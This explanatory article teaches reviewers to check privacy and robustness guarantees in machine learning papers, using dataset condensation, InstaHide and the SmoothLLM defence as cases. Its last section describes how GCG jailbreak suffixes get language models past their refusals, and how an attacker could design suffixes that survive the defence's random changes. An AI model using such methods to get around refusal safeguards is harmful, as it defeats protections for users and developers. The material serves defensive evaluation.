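# Informal guarantees in machine learning safety papers and how reviewers can catch them

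## What a guarantee is and where it can fail

Researchers who build machine learning systems often want to claim that a system keeps its training data private, resists tampering with its inputs, or no longer retains some of what it learned. They can test the system and report the results, which gives a measurement, or prove a theorem about it, which gives a guarantee. A guarantee states that the system has a property in every case that the stated conditions cover, including cases nobody tried. Some published guarantees rest on an argument that is heuristic (plausible, but short of a proof), incomplete, or about a different system from the one the researchers built. These are informal guarantees, and they are hard to spot because they look just like sound ones.

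A toy spam filter illustrates the difference. The filter reads two numbers from each email, a and b, computes the score 3a + 4b − 10, and marks the email as spam if the score is above zero. An email with a = 4 and b = 2 scores 10, so it goes to the spam folder. How far would the spammer have to move a and b to get the email through?

A tester might try 100 changes in random directions, each of length 2.001 (the straight-line distance from the old pair of numbers to the new one). Only about 1% of directions get the email through at that length, so the tester has a better than one in three chance of seeing no failure, and would then truthfully report that no attack worked. The guarantee is that no change shorter than 2 can get the email through, whatever method the spammer uses to find it. The score has to fall by 10, and a change of length d can lower it by at most 5d, because 5 is the length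 of the vector (3, 4). The limit is exact, because moving a to 2.8 and b to 0.4 is a change of length 2 and brings the score to zero.

Larger systems are much harder to test. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) consider a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials would have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure.

The spammer in this example knows the formula, wants one email to get through, and can change the numbers only by a limited amount. This description is a threat model, which states the knowledge, access and limits of the attacker that a claim covers. Without one, Carlini and colleagues argue, a proposed defence is usually either impossible or trivial to refute. An attack refutes the claim only if it stays within the threat model. If a paper claims robustness to changes of length 1.5 or less, an attack that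 needs a longer change may be worth publishing, but it does not refute the claim. By convention, the attacker knows how the defence works, and the defender may keep only a small secret that is easy to replace and that nobody can extract by querying the system, such as freshly drawn random numbers.

An adaptive attack is designed with full knowledge of the defence and limited only by the threat model. Many standard attacks follow the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input moves the output fastest. Some defences scramble the gradient, so these attacks fail even though the dangerous inputs still exist. An attacker who knows about the scrambling can recover the direction by querying the model or by optimising a different quantity. Resistance to off-the-shelf attacks is therefore weak evidence that a defence works, as the long record of broken defences shows.

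### Robustness, privacy and unlearning

Certified robustness extends the spam filter's guarantee to larger models. A certificate for an input x with radius r is a computed statement, backed by a theorem, that the model gives every input within distance r of x the same label as x. Each certificate covers only one input, and it can be valid even when the label is wrong, because it only guarantees that the label stays the same within the radius. The meaning of r also depends on how distance is measured. For images, r might limit the change to any single pixel or the total change across all pixels. Finding the exact worst case for a deep network usually takes too much computation, so certification methods generally produce a radius that is safe but smaller than the true maximum.

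Differential privacy bounds how much one person's data can change the probability of any output of an algorithm. A randomised algorithm M satisfies (epsilon, delta)-differential privacy if, for every two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's data, and for every set A of possible outputs,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in A] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in A] + \delta .$$

In the blog post *Differential privacy in (a bit) more detail*, Ted explains the definition of differential privacy with a survey about illegal drugs. Each respondent flips a coin in secret. On heads they answer truthfully; on tails they flip again and answer yes for heads and no for tails. A drug user says yes 75% of the time and a non-user 25% of the time. The ratio is 3, so epsilon is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1, and delta is zero. Someone who starts at even odds on whether a respondent uses drugs can be at most 75%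 sure after seeing the answer, whatever method they use.

*Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) gives the general reading: that paper shows that including a person's record can multiply or divide an attacker's odds of guessing right by no more than e to the power epsilon. Terada, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees via Operationally Equivalent $\varepsilon$*, set out the matching limit on how many true cases an attack can catch for a given rate of false alarms. With delta at zero, the two bounds give these figures for a small epsilon and a large one:

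| | epsilon = 0.2 | epsilon = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest factor by which the odds can change | 1.22 | 2,981 |
| A suspicion of 10% can rise to | 11.9% | 99.7% |
| Share of members an attack can catch while wrongly flagging 1% of non-members | 1.2% | 99.97% |

At epsilon = 0.2 the attacker does hardly better than guessing, while at epsilon = 8 the theorem rules out almost nothing. But epsilon is only an upper bound on leakage, so a system with epsilon = 8 may leak far less than the theorem allows. Ted reports in *What's up with all these large privacy budgets?* that differential privacy protects surprisingly well against real attacks even at large values of epsilon, for reasons researchers do not fully understand. A model trained at epsilon = 8 may well be private, but the evidence for that comes mostly from the attacks and only slightly from the theorem.

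*Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (2026) describes delta as the small probability with which the limit may fail, possibly completely. For example, a procedure that picks one record at random out of 100,000 and publishes it in full satisfies the definition with epsilon equal to zero and delta equal to one in 100,000, but one person loses all privacy. A reviewer should want delta far below one divided by the number of people in the data.

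Measurement can still refute a privacy guarantee. A membership inference attack guesses whether a given record was in a model's training data, and *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (Cebere, Erb and colleagues, 2026) describes how auditors use the attack's success rate to calculate the smallest epsilon the model could have. If an attack catches 30% of members while wrongly flagging 1% of non-members, and delta is negligible, epsilon must be at least the natural logarithm of 30, about 3.4. That result would refute a claimed epsilon of 0.2 but not one of 8. If the attack had done no better than chance, it would have proved nothing about either claim.

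Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if chosen data had never been used. The standard for comparison is a model retrained from scratch without that data. Unlearning is exact and easy for a simple average, where you subtract the number from the total and divide by one fewer. A neural network can't be corrected this way because each training step depends on the steps before it, so most methods approximate. Training is also random, so retraining twice gives two different models. A guarantee therefore has to compare the distribution of models that unlearning could produce with the distribution that retraining could produce, and the formal definition is modeled on differential privacy. Trying 500 prompts and finding that the model no longer recites a deleted passage is a measurement, often a useful one, but it doesn't rule out that another prompt would produce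 the passage.

### The five places

To give a guarantee, authors choose a formal property, state their assumptions, prove that the property follows, build the system, and describe the result in a sentence that other people will repeat. A mistake at any of these steps can invalidate the claim. It is sensible to check the steps in the same order, because time spent checking a proof is wasted if it proves the wrong property.

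A definition can be precise and still miss what readers care about. Under k-anonymity, an older standard for releasing data, each person's identifying details must match those of at least k − 1 others. A hospital table can meet this standard with k = 20 even if all twenty patients in a group have the same diagnosis. Anyone who knows a neighbour is in that group then learns the neighbour's diagnosis. A larger k doesn't reliably help. Ted points out that raising k from 20 to 30 will not stop a differencing attack, which compares overlapping releases.

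A guarantee can fail when the theorem is true but its assumptions don't hold in practice. In Ted's invented hospital example, epsilon is 7 for each visit. If the proof assumes one visit per patient, epsilon is also 7 for each patient. But for someone who came twice it is 14, which raises the cap on the change in odds from a factor of about 1,100 to about 1.2 million.

The standard example of a faulty proof comes from the paper that introduced Adam, a widely used method for training neural networks. The paper included a theorem that Adam converges on convex problems, which have a single valley to descend into. Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, recount that later work showed the proof to be incorrect. They also doubt that an applied paper about non-convex problems needed the theorem. Adam still worked well in practice, so a wrong proof removes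 one reason to believe a system is good without showing that the system is bad.

A single line of code can depart from a correct theorem. In the SmartNoise SDK, a library for differentially private analysis, Cebere and colleagues found a function that cleans the data of extreme values but then computes its result from the uncleaned data. The noise is calibrated to the cleaned data, but one extreme record in the uncleaned data can make the true sensitivity arbitrarily large. They found 13 privacy violations in an audit of 12 libraries.

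The last place a guarantee can fail is the sentence that reports the result. NIST, the US standards agency, gives the example of a software vendor who guarantees that re-identifying a person will be impossible. Differential privacy limits how far the odds can move, but it does not make re-identification impossible. *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* (2025) raises the related worry that the label "differential privacy" may suggest a theoretical guarantee when epsilon is too large to provide one. Machine-checking a proof does not prevent a paper from overstating the result. *Statistical Theory in the Age of Machine-Assisted Mathematics* (2026) discusses a theorem, verified in the proof-checking language Lean, that establishes less than its paper claims.

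Reports can also understate a guarantee. The US Census Bureau published an epsilon of 19.61, with a delta of one in ten billion, for the redistricting data from its 2020 census. Terada and colleagues show that these numbers hardly restrict an attacker, but that the Bureau's original guarantee, stated in a different variant of differential privacy, was much stronger. For an attacker who accepts 1% false alarms, the original guarantee matches an epsilon of about 4.25. Such an attacker can catch at most roughly 70% of true cases, which is still weak protection on paper.

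### Why heuristic arguments become theorems

Deliberate deception probably accounts for only a small part of this habit. Lipton and Steinhardt gave the best-known account of it in 2018 and called it "mathiness", a word they took from the economist Paul Romer. They meant a tangle of formal and informal claims where vague definitions hide problems in the theory and apparent technical depth makes weak arguments in the prose seem stronger. Lipton recalled that early in his PhD, an experienced colleague told him a paper needed more equations. The colleague was describing how reviewing works, not endorsing it.

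Their main example is the spurious theorem, which lends authority to a paper without supporting its central claim. Steinhardt offered one from his own work, a discussion of "staged strong Doeblin chains" with little bearing on the algorithm the paper proposed. They also objected to statements that are neither clearly formal nor clearly informal. One influential paper on training neural networks cites a result from statistical physics that local minima in high dimensions are "likely" to have an error close to the best possible. Without a theorem, a reader cannot tell whether the gap vanishes as the dimension grows or is merely small for typical settings, and so cannot check the claim.

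The evidence suggests that reviewers reward mathematics, but it is weaker than commonly believed. Eriksson (2012), in *The nonsense math effect*, showed two research abstracts to 200 people with postgraduate degrees and added a meaningless equation from an unrelated paper to one of them. Readers tended to rate the abstract with the equation higher, but Eriksson found no such effect among those with degrees in mathematics, science, technology or medicine, the fields most machine learning reviewers come from. *What Drives Paper Acceptance?* (2025) reports that among 8,624 submissions to the 2025 ICLR conference, scores for contribution rose with the number of equations and tables. This is a correlation, and papers with more equations may also be the ones that took more effort. Konan, Liu and Liu (2026), in *PaperScorer*, found that accepted papers also have more text, figures and citations.

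Reviewers' complaints are perhaps better evidence of the pressure on authors. The catalogue of common criticisms in *ActReview* (2026) includes missing proofs and guarantees. An author who has a working method and a decent intuition for why it works can expect that objection and answer it with a theorem in the appendix. But the same catalogue shows that reviewers also criticize overstated claims and theory whose assumptions fail in practice.

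Flawed theorems also get published because proofs tend to sit in appendices and reviewers have little time for them. *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) reports that submissions to ICLR grew from 1,013 in 2018 to 19,619 in 2026. The study ran an AI error-checker over 2,500 published papers, which flagged an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper, 54% of them mathematical. Experts checked 316 of the flagged mistakes and confirmed 263. Most were minor, so the study does not show that half of all theorems are false, but all the papers had passed review. Statistics has the same problem, although its journals take longer to review papers. *A Case for a "Refutations and Critiques" Track in Statistics Journals* (2025) describes a published article in which every major result contains an error, and argues that a diligent reviewer could have caught some of the errors without working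 through the whole supplement.

Heuristic arguments are still useful because they show researchers where to look, often years before a proof exists. Lipton and Steinhardt defend speculation that is labelled as such, and their model is the paper that introduced dropout, a training technique that switches off parts of a network at random. That paper speculates at length about a parallel with sexual reproduction, but does so in a section marked "Motivation", where readers would not mistake it for a result. The paper that introduced batch normalisation, another standard technique, did not label its explanation as speculation. It attributed the technique's success to "internal covariate shift", a term it never defined precisely enough to test, and later papers repeated the explanation as established fact even though some research suggested it was wrong.

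Lipton and Steinhardt also concede that strict standards have drawbacks. The 2012 paper that set off the boom in deep learning for images combined several techniques without testing them separately, and some turned out to be unnecessary. Waiting for those tests would probably have done the field more harm than good. Lipton and Steinhardt would rather see an idea published even if it cannot meet their standards, but they ask authors to make clear which questions are open and which are solved, because nobody works on a problem that everyone wrongly believes is solved.

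## Restating the claim so that it can be checked

A review should begin by restating the paper's main claim as one sentence that could be proved or refuted. Abstracts rarely contain such a sentence, so the reviewer has to assemble it from the body of the paper. It should name the property, the system that has it, and the attacker. It should also state the quantifiers (whether the claim holds for every record or for an average one) and whether any bound on the leakage is an upper or a lower bound. If the paper omits any of these, the reviewer already has a question to raise before reading the proof.

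*Privacy for Free* (Dong, Zhao and Lyu, 2022) makes a claim that is good to practise on because it got past expert readers. The paper won an outstanding paper award at ICML, one of the largest machine learning conferences (AIhub, *Congratulations to the ICML2022 outstanding paper award winners*, 2022). Within months, *No Free Lunch in "Privacy for Free"* (Carlini, Feldman and Nasr, 2022) disputed nearly every part of it.

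The paper is about dataset condensation, which compresses a large training set into a small synthetic one that should train a model almost as well. For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 50,000 small photographs in ten classes, the synthetic set might hold 500 images. Researchers developed condensation to make training more efficient. Dong and colleagues proposed that it also protects the privacy of the people in the original data. In their abstract, they call it a better way to produce private training data than existing generators, "thus providing privacy for free", and mention a theoretical proof, a connection to differential privacy and resistance to membership inference attacks.

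The paper supports a much narrower claim than most readers would infer from this. They would expect a model trained on condensed data to satisfy differential privacy with a small epsilon for every record in the original data, with no loss of accuracy.

Its main method, distribution matching, passes real and synthetic images through randomly initialised neural networks and adjusts the synthetic images until their average features match those of the real ones. The synthetic images start as either copies of real photographs or random noise, and this choice matters a great deal.

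### One attack, two populations

The crudest way to condense a dataset is to train on 500 real images picked at random. Dong and colleagues reported an attack advantage of 92.8% against this baseline on CIFAR-10, and of 1.06% against distribution matching started from noise. Attack advantage is twice the amount by which the attacker's success rate exceeds 50%, so random guessing scores 0% and a perfect attack scores 100%.

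The two numbers come from tests on different populations. In the test of the new method, half of CIFAR-10 served as members and half as non-members, and the attacker had to tell them apart. In the test of the baseline, the attacker only had to separate the images the model had trained on from an equal number it had not. Carlini and colleagues reran the baseline on the full population and measured an advantage of 1.6%. The new method's advantage was 1.06%, plus or minus 1.2 points, so it shows no significant improvement over the baseline of picking images at random.

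The baseline could never have scored much higher. Of the 50,000 images, 25,000 are members, and the model trains on s of them. The best possible attacker works out exactly which s images those are. The model holds no information about the other members, because it never saw them, so the attacker does best by calling every remaining image a non-member. That is right for all 25,000 non-members, which gives

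$$\text{advantage} \le 2\left(\frac{25{,}000 + s}{50{,}000} - \frac{1}{2}\right) = \frac{s}{25{,}000}.$$

With s = 500 the ceiling is 2%. Carlini and colleagues state this figure without deriving it, and they describe the subset as 1% of the members. That would be 250 images, giving a ceiling of 1%. The 2% figure is right for 50 images per class, because those 500 images are 1% of the whole collection and 2% of the members.

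The same arithmetic shows how 92.8% and 1.6% can both be fair descriptions of the same model. If an attack has an advantage of 92.8% on the images the model used, and those are 2% of the members, its advantage over everybody is about 0.02 × 92.8%, or 1.9%. The model almost completely exposes the 500 people whose photographs went into training, but the average over everyone hides this. The new method's low average therefore can't establish that it protects each person either.

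Dong and colleagues did disclose the change, writing that "we vary a little bit the attack setting". Their paper also includes a like-for-like comparison on the small population, with condensation started from real photographs. There the method scored 64.2% against the baseline's 92.8% on CIFAR-10, but 83.7% against 21.0% on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small grey pictures of clothing. Carlini and colleagues call the two schemes comparable in this setting, which is a loose description because the method helped on CIFAR-10 and did far worse on Fashion-MNIST. More tellingly, synthetic images from an ordinary generator with no privacy protection also scored about zero on the test that gave 1.06%, so passing that test is poor evidence of protection.

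"Free" is part of the claim too. Distribution matching reached 59% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at this size, while the best models trained on the full data exceed 96%. Carlini and colleagues compared it with DP-SGD, the standard private training method, which limits the influence of each example and adds noise:

| Method on CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy | Epsilon | Attack advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution matching | 59% | none proved | 1.06 ± 1.2% |
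| DP-SGD, same network | 61% | 8 | 2.8 ± 0.8% |
| DP-SGD, same network, very little noise | 77% | over 5,000 | 3.0 ± 1.0% |
| DP-SGD, two earlier papers | 64% and 66% | 2 | under 0.8% |

The rebuttal's abstract also needs restating where it describes the attack success rate of DP-SGD as "(provably) lower". At epsilon = 2, the theorem allows an attacker who starts at even odds to be right up to 88% of the time, an advantage of 76%, so the proof alone doesn't give a figure anywhere near 0.8%. DP-SGD does have a proved upper limit on attack success, which distribution matching lacks.

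### A floor in the place of a ceiling

Dong and colleagues also reported an "empirical" epsilon of 2.30, which they calculated from the success rate of a strong membership inference attack. In a comparison on Fashion-MNIST, they listed it under "DP budget" alongside the proven values of 2 and 10 for other generators. Their method reached 85% accuracy with 1% as many images as the original dataset, while the best of those generators reached 71%, so it appeared to be more accurate and leak less than the generators with an epsilon of 10.

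But the numbers in that column bound epsilon from opposite sides. The proved values are upper bounds, whereas an attack that yields 2.30 shows, at best, that epsilon is at least 2.30, and the true value could be 5 or infinity. A weaker attack would have produced a smaller number. A reviewer can quickly check any privacy figure by asking whether a weaker attack would have made the claim look stronger. If so, the figure is a lower bound.

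The figure of 2.30 isn't a reliable lower bound either. It is the natural logarithm of 10, the ratio of true to false positives, and Carlini and colleagues object that it comes from a single point on a curve, with no confidence interval. Ten correct identifications and one false alarm, in groups of equal size, would produce it, and a second false alarm would lower it to 1.6. Earlier privacy audits accounted for such chance results by requiring 95% confidence.

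Dong and colleagues acknowledged that the empirical value is not equivalent to the real epsilon. They justified the comparison by treating membership inference by an attacker who can only query the model as the sole threat. That threat model is legitimate, but 2.30 would be an upper bound under it only if their attack were the best that such an attacker could mount, and they gave no argument for that.

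### Averages and worst cases

Differential privacy covers every record in every possible dataset, but an attack experiment usually reports an average over the records in one dataset. Carlini and colleagues point out that the average epsilon can be 0.2 even when an identifiable tenth of the data is completely exposed.

Suppose an attack is tested on 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, and 100 of each belong to a recognisable group, such as patients with a rare disease. The attack classifies everyone in this group correctly and flips a coin for everyone else. It flags 100 + 450 = 550 members and 450 non-members as members. The ratio of these two counts is 1.22 and its logarithm is 0.2, which looks like strong privacy even though the attack identifies all 100 members in the group.

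Carlini and colleagues tested condensation itself on a bad case by building two versions of CIFAR-10 that differ by one image. They removed almost all the pictures in one class, leaving one in the first version and two in the second, so the synthetic images for that class had to take all their features from those pictures. They condensed each version many times, starting from noise, and trained models on the results. An attacker given one of these models identified which version it came from 100% of the time. Differential privacy with a small epsilon would have made the two versions almost indistinguishable.

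A claim of differential privacy covers every pair of neighboring datasets, including this one, so it isn't enough to reply that nobody condenses a class with only one picture in it. That reply would be fair if the claim were only about typical photographs. Real datasets also contain people who are nearly alone in their category.

A checkable claim should also specify how bad a case the experiment tests. Zhao and Zhang (2025), in *Does Training with Synthetic Data Truly Protect Privacy?*, retested condensation on deliberately mislabelled images. Models tend to memorise such images, so they stand in for the most vulnerable records. The study used larger synthetic sets, with 1,000 images per class, and measured how many members an attack identified while wrongly flagging 0.1% of non-members. The attack identified 18.02% of members when distribution matching started from real photographs. Starting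 from noise reduced this to 0.24%, hardly more than guessing, but accuracy fell from 84% to 73%.

The 18% is another average over two very different groups. Zhao and Zhang found that the attack caught 88.89% of the mislabelled images that had served as starting points and 0.16% of the others. About a fifth of the photographs served as starting points, and a fifth of 88.89% is close to 18%.

The noise-started version resisted this attack well, and Dong and colleagues were right that it resists standard attacks. But the version that leaked 0.24% on mislabelled images is essentially the one that Carlini and colleagues broke every time on a pair of datasets they had designed. Zhao and Zhang note that stronger test records than theirs may exist. They also found that DP-SGD reached 83% accuracy while leaking 0.40%, a better trade-off than either version of distribution matching achieved.

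Their experiments also give a reason to be precise about the property. With a different condensation method, started from real photographs, the attack caught only 1.51% of members, but the synthetic images looked almost identical to the private ones, so anyone who received the synthetic set could effectively see the private photographs. A membership inference score measures how well an attack on the model can tell who was in the data, but a patient may care more about whether strangers can see the scan.

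### The system in the theorem

According to the abstract, the paper proves its result for linear feature extractors and then extends it to non-linear ones. A linear extractor only takes weighted sums of pixels. The networks in the experiments are non-linear, so the reviewer needs to know how much of the proof still holds for them.

In the linear case the whole algorithm reduces to one line. If the starting images are s′, with average s̄′, and the real images have average x̄, each synthetic image is

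$$s_i = s'_i - \bar{s}' + \bar{x}.$$

The algorithm shifts all the starting images by the same amount so that their average matches the average of the real data. When they start as a random sample of real photographs, the two averages are already close, so the "synthetic" images are real photographs, almost unchanged. When they start as noise, the result is noise plus the average photograph. Carlini and colleagues argue that such a transformation can't noticeably improve a model, so the analysis isn't useful for understanding condensation.

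That may be slightly too harsh, because the class averages do carry some information. Dong and colleagues tried the linear version on CIFAR-10 and got about 27% accuracy, where guessing gives 10%. But 27% is far below 59%, and the paper's accuracy results are for the non-linear system. For that system, they showed with a two-layer network that a kind of weighted average still lines up, and they found in experiments that the averages draw closer in deeper networks, but they did not prove the privacy bound again for this system.

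The bound has restrictions that the abstract omits. It limits the effect of removing one record, provided that record was not used as a starting image. When the starting images are real photographs, the theorem therefore excludes exactly the people whom the attacks expose. The abstract gives the size of the effect as O(m/n) for m synthetic and n original images, which hides a constant. In the proof, m/n is multiplied by twice the product of the largest possible size of an image and the fastest rate at which the loss (the model's error score) can change as an image changes. With 500 synthetic and 50,000 original images, m/n is only 0.01, but if that product is 1,000, the first term of the bound is 20. Without a value for that product, the theorem gives no epsilon.

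The proof also assumes that training picks a model at random, with probability proportional to e^(−total loss). This rule is called the exponential mechanism, and it satisfies differential privacy by itself. Changing one record changes a model's total loss by at most r, the range of the loss on a single record. The model's unnormalised probability therefore changes by a factor of at most e^r, and so does the normalising constant, so epsilon is at most 2r. This argument doesn't use condensation, so under the same assumption, training directly on the 50,000 originals would also be private. Carlini and colleagues trace the assumption to earlier work that used it to design attacks, where it did no harm because nobody's privacy depended on it.

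### The aftermath

Dong and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply. In January 2026, the paper's official ICML page still carried the original claim without a correction, and its Sony AI page repeated the claim without mentioning the rebuttal. The body of the paper made a weaker claim than the abstract from the start. Its conclusion lists condensation methods that satisfy a formal version of differential privacy as future work.

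Later work repeated the abstract's claim. More than a year after the rebuttal, Odoh (2024), in *Connect the dots*, cites the paper as having "proved the link" between condensation and differential privacy. Others accepted the correction. *A Discrepancy-Based Perspective on Dataset Condensation* (2025) warns readers not to confuse resistance to membership inference with a formal guarantee, and says that nothing in it should be read as a claim that condensation is provably private.

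*Differentially Private Dataset Condensation* (Zheng and Li, 2024) supplies the kind of proof that the original claim needed. Its main algorithm also matches average features and starts from noise. At each step, it takes a random sample of real images, shrinks any feature vector longer than a fixed limit, adds up the vectors, and adds random noise to the total before comparing it with the synthetic images. One person's data can therefore shift the total by no more than the fixed limit, and the noise is large enough to obscure a shift of that size. The theorem adds up the leakage over 10,000 steps and covers the non-linear networks that the paper actually uses.

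The guarantee reduces accuracy. On CIFAR-10, with 50 synthetic images per class, they report 59.69% accuracy for ordinary distribution matching, 52.68% for their algorithm at epsilon = 6.72, and 42.40% at epsilon = 1. Accuracy therefore drops by 7 points at a weak privacy setting and 17 at a strong one. Their linear algorithm, which adds noise to sums of raw images, reached only about 26%, close to what Dong and colleagues got from their linear case. Their delta of 1 in 100,000 deserves a reviewer's question because it is only half of 1/50,000, one divided by the number of records, which leaves little margin.

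### InstaHide

The claim behind InstaHide was harder to restate because it had no formal definition of privacy. Huang, Song, Li and Arora proposed the scheme in 2020 so that hospitals or companies could train a shared model without revealing their images. InstaHide blends each private image with several others, using random weights, and then flips the signs of randomly chosen pixel values. It makes a new blend each time the image is used in training. Huang and colleagues described this as encryption and argued by analogy that an attacker would have to solve a relative of the subset sum problem to undo a blend. The subset sum problem is to find which few items in a long list add up to a given total, and computer scientists believe that its worst cases take an impractical amount of time to solve.

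If that is true, an attacker will struggle, in the worst case, to identify the exact images in a blend. The attacker might still be able to see the private image clearly by some other method, and a definition of privacy would have had to rule that out.

Carlini and eight co-authors described an attack that did not require solving the hard problem in *Is Private Learning Possible with Instance Encoding?*. They took the absolute value of every pixel, which makes the random sign flips irrelevant. They then trained a neural network to recognise when two encodings contain the same private image, grouped the encodings accordingly, and solved for the image that each group had in common, treating everything else in the blends as noise. The InstaHide team had published a challenge with 5,000 encodings of 100 private images, and the attack recovered recognisable versions of the originals. Carlini and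 his co-authors also proved limits on what any scheme of this type can achieve under definitions that, like differential privacy, require an attacker to be unable to tell two cases apart.

InstaHide's four authors and Samyak Gupta replied in 2021 with *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*. They argued that in federated learning, where several parties train one model together, the parties share gradients (the updates to the model) but not the encodings. An attacker would first have to reconstruct the encodings from the gradients, which takes a lot of computation and introduces errors. They concluded that defences, especially in combination, can fend off existing attacks with a small loss of accuracy.

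This is a sensible argument for a narrower claim. It assumes an attacker with less access than the challenge offered, and it covers only the attacks that existed in 2021. Calling the scheme encryption suggested that it would also withstand future attacks.

### A template

The restated claim can take this form:

> For every [record, input or dataset] that meets [conditions], [the system, with its settings] keeps [a defined quantity] [at or below, or at or above] [a number], against an attacker with [knowledge, access and limits]. The support is [a proof, or an experiment on a stated population].

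If the evidence concerns an average, "for every" has to become "on average over". One paper often needs more than one sentence, because its theorem and its experiments are about different systems. Filled in for the condensation papers, the parts look like this:

| | Dong and colleagues, theorem | Dong and colleagues, experiment | Zheng and Li, theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property | Small change in the distribution of trained models | Low advantage for a membership inference attack | Differential privacy |
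| System | Condensation with a linear extractor, and training that follows the exponential mechanism | Condensation from noise with a non-linear network | The non-linear algorithm as run |
| Attacker | Anyone who sees the trained model | One attack that reads the model's loss on each image | Anyone who sees the synthetic images, with any other knowledge |
| Quantifier | Every record except the starting images | Average over random CIFAR-10 images | Every record in every dataset |
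| Bound | Ceiling of order m/n, constant unknown | Measured at 1.06 ± 1.2%, no ceiling | Ceiling: epsilon 6.72, delta one in 100,000 |

A reviewer who has read the paper and still can't fill a slot should send the authors the incomplete sentence and ask them to finish it. Their answer also settles which attacks would count as a refutation, which is much easier to agree on before anyone has run an attack.

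## Testing whether the assumptions hold and fit the claim

A restated claim usually contains a condition, such as "for every attack that fits this description". A proof takes its conditions as given, so reading it carefully cannot show whether they are true. For each condition, a reviewer can ask whether it nearly restates the conclusion, whether anyone has measured if it holds, and whether the attacker can make it false. The theorem about condensed data has the first problem, because it assumes a training rule that protects privacy even without condensation.

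### The SmoothLLM certificate

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is a prompt that gets a harmful answer anyway. One well-known attack, GCG, uses the model's gradients to find a string of apparent nonsense that makes the model comply when added to the end of a request. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SMOOTHLLM*, noticed that these suffixes are fragile. GCG succeeded on 98% of requests to Vicuna and 51% of requests to Llama 2, both open models, but randomly changing 10% of the characters in the suffix could bring both rates below 1%.

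The SmoothLLM defence makes N copies of every prompt and replaces some randomly chosen characters in each copy. It runs the model on all the copies and uses a classifier to judge which responses are harmful. It then returns a response that agrees with the majority, treating a tie as safe.

The certificate for this defence rests on one assumption. A suffix is k-unstable if the jailbreak fails whenever k or more of its characters have changed, and succeeds whenever fewer have. Let α be the probability that one randomly altered copy does not produce a jailbreak. Under the assumption, α is simply the probability that the random changes hit at least k characters of the suffix. The defence works if at least half of the copies are harmless, which has probability

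$$\sum_{N/2\,\le\, j\,\le\, N}\frac{N!}{j!\,(N-j)!}\;\alpha^{j}\,(1-\alpha)^{N-j},$$

where j is the number of harmless copies. This is the chance of getting at least N/2 heads from N tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability α.

The theorem assumes that changing enough characters defeats the attack. This is very close to the conclusion, since the defence consists of changing characters. The proof only calculates how often random changes land in the suffix and how often a majority vote comes out right, and nothing in it concerns language models. Robey and colleagues openly called the assumption "simplifying" and introduced it to help choose the number of copies and the share of characters to change, which is a sensible use for it. But they also described the result as a guarantee that SmoothLLM mitigates suffix-based jailbreaks, and later authors have called it the first formal certificate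 against jailbreaks.

As for measurement, the original paper's evidence already showed a success rate that was low but above zero. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, looked more closely. They generated attacks for 500 harmful requests and measured how often the attacks still worked after k characters of the suffix had changed. For GCG on Llama 2, with randomly scattered changes, their fitted curve is

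$$\text{success rate} \approx 0.292\,e^{-0.376k} + 0.013.$$

It gives 4.4% at k = 6 and never falls below 1.3%, however many characters change. They also tested PAIR, an attack in which a second language model rewrites the request in persuasive ordinary language. Its success rate fell more slowly and levelled off at a higher value. No value of k makes the original assumption true for these attacks.

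An attacker can also make the assumption less accurate. GCG keeps suffixes that work, whether or not they are fragile, but an attacker who knows about SmoothLLM could search for ones that survive random changes. Robey and colleagues tried this on a simplified stand-in for their defence, because the real one has no usable gradient. The resulting suffixes were no stronger than ordinary ones. This is some evidence for the defence, but the stand-in may have been a poor guide to the real system.

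### The repaired certificate

Kumarappan and Mehrotra replaced the assumption with a weaker one. A suffix is (k, ε)-unstable if the jailbreak succeeds with probability at most ε once at least k of the suffix's characters have changed. This ε bounds the defence's failure rate on a single copy and is unrelated to the privacy parameter. The new lower bound on α is (1 − ε) times the probability that at least k of the suffix's characters change.

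The case study uses a 240-character prompt whose last 100 characters are the suffix. The defence changes 24 characters in each of 10 copies, and k is 6. On average, 10 of the 24 changes land in the suffix, and the probability that at least 6 do is 0.978. With ε = 0.05, α is at least 0.95 × 0.978 = 0.929. The probability that at least 5 of the 10 copies are harmless is then 99.998%.

Now suppose that an attacker finds suffixes that survive 60% of the time. With ε = 0.6, α is only guaranteed to be 0.4 × 0.978 = 0.391, and the bound falls to 34.5%. The same calculation for other values gives:

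| ε | α is at least | Bound with 10 copies | Bound with 20 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (original assumption) | 0.978 | 99.999998% | over 99.999999% |
| 0.05 | 0.929 | 99.998% | 99.999998% |
| 0.3 | 0.685 | 94.0% | 97.5% |
| 0.6 | 0.391 | 34.5% | 22% |

The last row shows that extra copies can make the bound worse. This happens once α drops below one half, because a majority vote amplifies whichever side is ahead. In this setting, α falls below one half when ε exceeds about 0.49.

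Anyone who repeats this calculation should take the formula for α from the revised paper. The main text of the original uses M, the number of changed characters, in a binomial coefficient that needs the suffix length. With the numbers above, the original formula's probabilities for all possible outcomes add up to about 0.00006 instead of 1. The original paper's plots show high success probabilities, so this is probably a misprint and not an error in the calculations.

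The repaired theorem is an improvement because it makes the important number, ε, explicit. But someone still has to estimate ε, and Kumarappan and Mehrotra do so from known attacks. They recommend fitting a new curve for each model and attack, which gives no value for an attack that nobody has invented yet. Their threat model also excludes an attacker who sees the random seeds or adjusts the suffix while the defence is running. Assuming the seeds are hidden is reasonable, since the defender draws fresh ones each time. The larger gap is that none of the suffixes used for the estimate were designed to survive random changes. An attacker who designs such a suffix is in effect choosing ε, and the certificate does not limit what value they can choose.

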